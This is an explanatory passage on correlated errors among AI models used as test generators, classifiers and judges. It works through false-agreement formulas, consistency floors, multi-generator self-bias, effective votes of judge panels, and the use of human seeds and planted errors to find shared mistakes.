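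Correlations from different studies aren't always comparable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Because the same outcome is subtracted in both errors, even two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors. We therefore can't use this figure to estimate how often two classifiers would mislabel the same comment.

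### How many mistakes does a correlation hide?

The number depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. They define false agreement, FA, as the share of false claims that both models accept. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

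FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent mistakes would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated ones. The same formula works for any cases on which each model is either right or wrong. When both error rates are 10%, it becomes FA = 1% + 9% × ρ:

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | False agreement |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% |
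| 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

If the generator and target each get 10% of cases wrong, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement only from 4.2% to 3.3%. Reducing both error rates to 8% would have the same effect with the correlation still at 0.36. If the generator with the lower correlation gets 15% of cases wrong, false agreement is 4.3%, slightly higher than the original 4.2%.

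In the earlier example of 1,000 generated cases, the tester has an error rate of 10% and the target 5%. The tester would miss about 5 of the target's 50 errors if the two models' mistakes were independent, and about 29 if their mistakes had a correlation of 0.36.

The correlations of 0.36 and 0.26 come from Gorbett and colleagues' comparison of model families, meaning groups of models from the same developer. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families on five datasets. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, rather than relying only on the models' written answers. A mass-mean probe compares that activity with the averages for true and false claims, while a logistic probe learns a boundary between the two.

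| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | False agreement, same family | False agreement, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation with both kinds of probe, but false agreement rose slightly with logistic probes. One reason is that two families contained only one model each. These two models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both kinds of pair. With mass-mean probes, it was still lower for mixed pairs (8.9%) than for same-family pairs (9.8%).

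False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so choosing a good pair matters far more than choosing models from two different developers. When the researchers compared only models of similar size, the difference in correlation between same-family and mixed-family pairs was no longer statistically significant. They suspect that many shared errors come from claims that are difficult for every model, such as popular misconceptions. If so, using a generator from a different developer won't help much with an insinuation that most models have learned to read as harmless.

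### Finding shared errors without labels

A tester can prove that some shared errors exist without knowing any correct answers. Gorbett and colleagues do this with pairs of complementary claims, where exactly one claim in each pair is true. For a comment, the pair might be "This comment breaks the policy" and "This comment does not break the policy". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so if two models do this on the same pair, they share an error.

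The consistency floor is the share of pairs in which both models accept both the true claim and the false one. False agreement can't be lower than this floor. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10%, and the floor is 6%.

The floor can't reveal the other four errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' terms, a model flips a pair when it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The two answers are consistent, so without a label they look like correct answers. If the target and the generator both accept "does not break the policy" for the spoons comment and both reject "breaks the policy", the floor is zero for that case.

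A better calculation on the same answers can't fix this. If we swapped which claim in a pair was true, the models' answers would stay the same, but a shared success would become a shared error. The floor can rise above zero only if models contradict themselves, so it is least informative for consistent models, which testers would prefer to use.

The researchers measured the floor for the models' written answers after correcting for their tendency to say yes. For typical pairs of models on three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. The floor, which is the minimum share that had to be false, was 2% to 11%. The floor is therefore useful as a warning, but a low floor doesn't mean that two models share few errors.

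The claims in each pair also have to be complements, so that exactly one is true. "This comment is friendly" and "This comment is abusive" can both be false, and both claims in a badly written pair could be true. If two models correctly accepted both, they would appear to share an error.

### Does it help to use several generators?

Combining generators can almost eliminate self-bias, but it does much less to reduce mistakes that all the models share. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the generators combine their lists of topics, reword one another's questions, and review their labels using the other models' answers. The method then merges their tests, giving more weight to those whose results resemble the merged test's.

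In mathematics, the first three changes reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100. Merging the tests reduced it to 0.022, and weighting them reduced it to 0.014. Across all the experiments, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation between models' scores on the generated tests and their scores on human-written ones also rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

These results and Gorbett and colleagues' finding that mixing model families barely reduces false agreement can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Self-bias measures a model's advantage over other models, and a mistake that every model makes gives none of them an advantage.

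Suppose five generators each write 100 cases and mislabel 10. Five of each generator's wrong labels come from a misconception that all five models share, and the other five are unique to that generator. On its own test, a model gets credit for all 10 wrong answers, while each of the others gets credit for only the 5 shared ones. A combined test with 20 cases from each generator contains 5 wrong labels from the shared misconception and one individual mistake from each model. Every model gets credit for 6 wrong answers, so self-bias is zero, but false agreement has fallen only from 10% to 6%. Adding more generators that share the misconception can't bring it below 5%.

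The label accuracy in Yuan and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. Self-bias almost disappeared, but the share of correct labels in mathematics, as judged by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. A closer match with human-written tests doesn't rule out shared mistakes either. If shared mistakes raise every model's score by the same amount, the models stay in the same order. That may be acceptable when comparing models, but it doesn't help find one target's errors.

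Giving more weight to agreement could even harm boundary testing. If only one generator correctly labels insinuations as toxic, it may change its label when given the other models' answers, and its test may receive less weight because the results are unusual. A tester should show such disagreements to the owner before any model resolves them.

Adding judges has a similar limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The study uses a formula for the number of independent votes that k judges are worth if the average correlation between their errors is φ:

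k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Choosing one judge from each model family didn't help, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families.

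Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, but many of the questions divided those people, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority views. The problem remained, however, on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, and the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on those. A unanimous panel therefore doesn't replace checking apparent passes with the owner.

A more accurate generator may help more than one unrelated to the target. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied programs that still run after a software update but return wrong results. Models chose repairs from lists of code fragments, and tests determined which repairs were released. Different models wrote the test inputs, but the expected outputs always came from the old program. Because no model labeled the tests, the study isolates the effect of missing test cases.

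Tests with only typical inputs let through 41.0% of all possible wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input that the researchers based on the update's release notes reduced this to 6.5%. Three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, which was given the release notes but not the repairs, achieved almost the same result, 7.0%.

The researchers also found that models did no worse when they tested their own repairs than when they tested one another's, and that the strongest model wrote the best tests. The comparison covered only 21 tasks and four models, and the researchers planned it after seeing other results. The results still fit the false-agreement formula, in which a generator that makes fewer errors can be better than one whose errors are less correlated with the target's.

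### Bringing in cases from people

Human-written seeds and real cases are better remedies for missing cases, because they can include kinds of input that the generator wouldn't produce. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that tests built from models' output missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. The models' errors were also much more alike than the human programmers' errors. When model-written programs that had passed one widely used benchmark were submitted to the programming site LeetCode, its tests rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

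Writing more tests of the same sort has diminishing returns. Ma and colleagues apply the formula that Kohli uses for judges to tests, and estimate that the chance of catching a faulty program levels off at

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ),

where p is the chance that one test catches it and ρ is the correlation between tests. If p and ρ are both 0.1, the limit is about 65%, however many tests the generator writes. This is an approximation, but in their experiments the detection rate did level off below 100%.

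The researchers' own method gives the generator both correct human solutions and real incorrect submissions, and has it look for differences between them and write tests that target those differences. These tests caught 90.6% of incorrect submissions, but they caught every known incorrect submission for only 32.6% of the problems. A high average catch rate can therefore leave gaps in most parts of the concept. Simpler human hints, such as extreme input values, helped much less. Adding them to randomly generated inputs raised the share of problems where the tests caught every known incorrect submission from 23.4% to 28.0%.

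The website operator could find the first few insinuations that a search like CoDev's needs among comments that users reported but the classifier allowed. Appeals against removed comments are useful too, but they reveal only false alarms. The operator would still need a random sample of real comments, because users don't recognize some insults and don't report all the others.

Seeds don't ensure correct labels, so the owner also needs to check some cases where the generator and the target agree. In the example of 1,000 cases with a correlation of 0.36, about 907 cases appear to pass, but 29 of them are shared errors. If the owner labels a random sample of 100 of these passes, there is a 96% chance of finding at least one shared error. At half a minute per case, this takes 50 minutes.

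The owner may find more shared errors by starting with the passes the models were least confident about. Among jointly accepted claims, Gorbett and colleagues found with logistic probes that about 23% of the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. A classifier trained to detect shared errors did well on data like its training data, but much worse on new datasets. Neither approach would pick out the spoons comment if both models were confident that it was harmless, so the owner should still review some passes at random.

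### Planting errors with known answers

A tester can measure how much a generator overlooks by giving it known errors to find. For example, the tester could instruct a copy of the target to allow insinuations, then see whether the generator writes any that the copy wrongly allows. To test an LLM judge, the tester could mix known wrong verdicts with correct ones and count how many of the wrong ones the judge accepts. Because the tester already knows the answers, they can detect a failure even when the models agree.

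How well tests appear to perform depends on how hard the planted errors are to detect. Chen and colleagues added 233 wrong program fragments designed to match the old program on typical inputs. Their unusual input let through 5.8% of all wrong repairs in the enlarged collection, but 16.8% of those that used the difficult fragments. GPT-5.6-luna's inputs let through 5.8% and 15.3%, respectively. If only obvious errors had been planted, both sets of tests would have looked much better than they were.

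Planted errors can also be easier to catch than a strong model's natural ones. In a later experiment, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. Among wrong programs that ran without an error message, the unusual input reduced the share that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open-weight model, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna, which made few mistakes.
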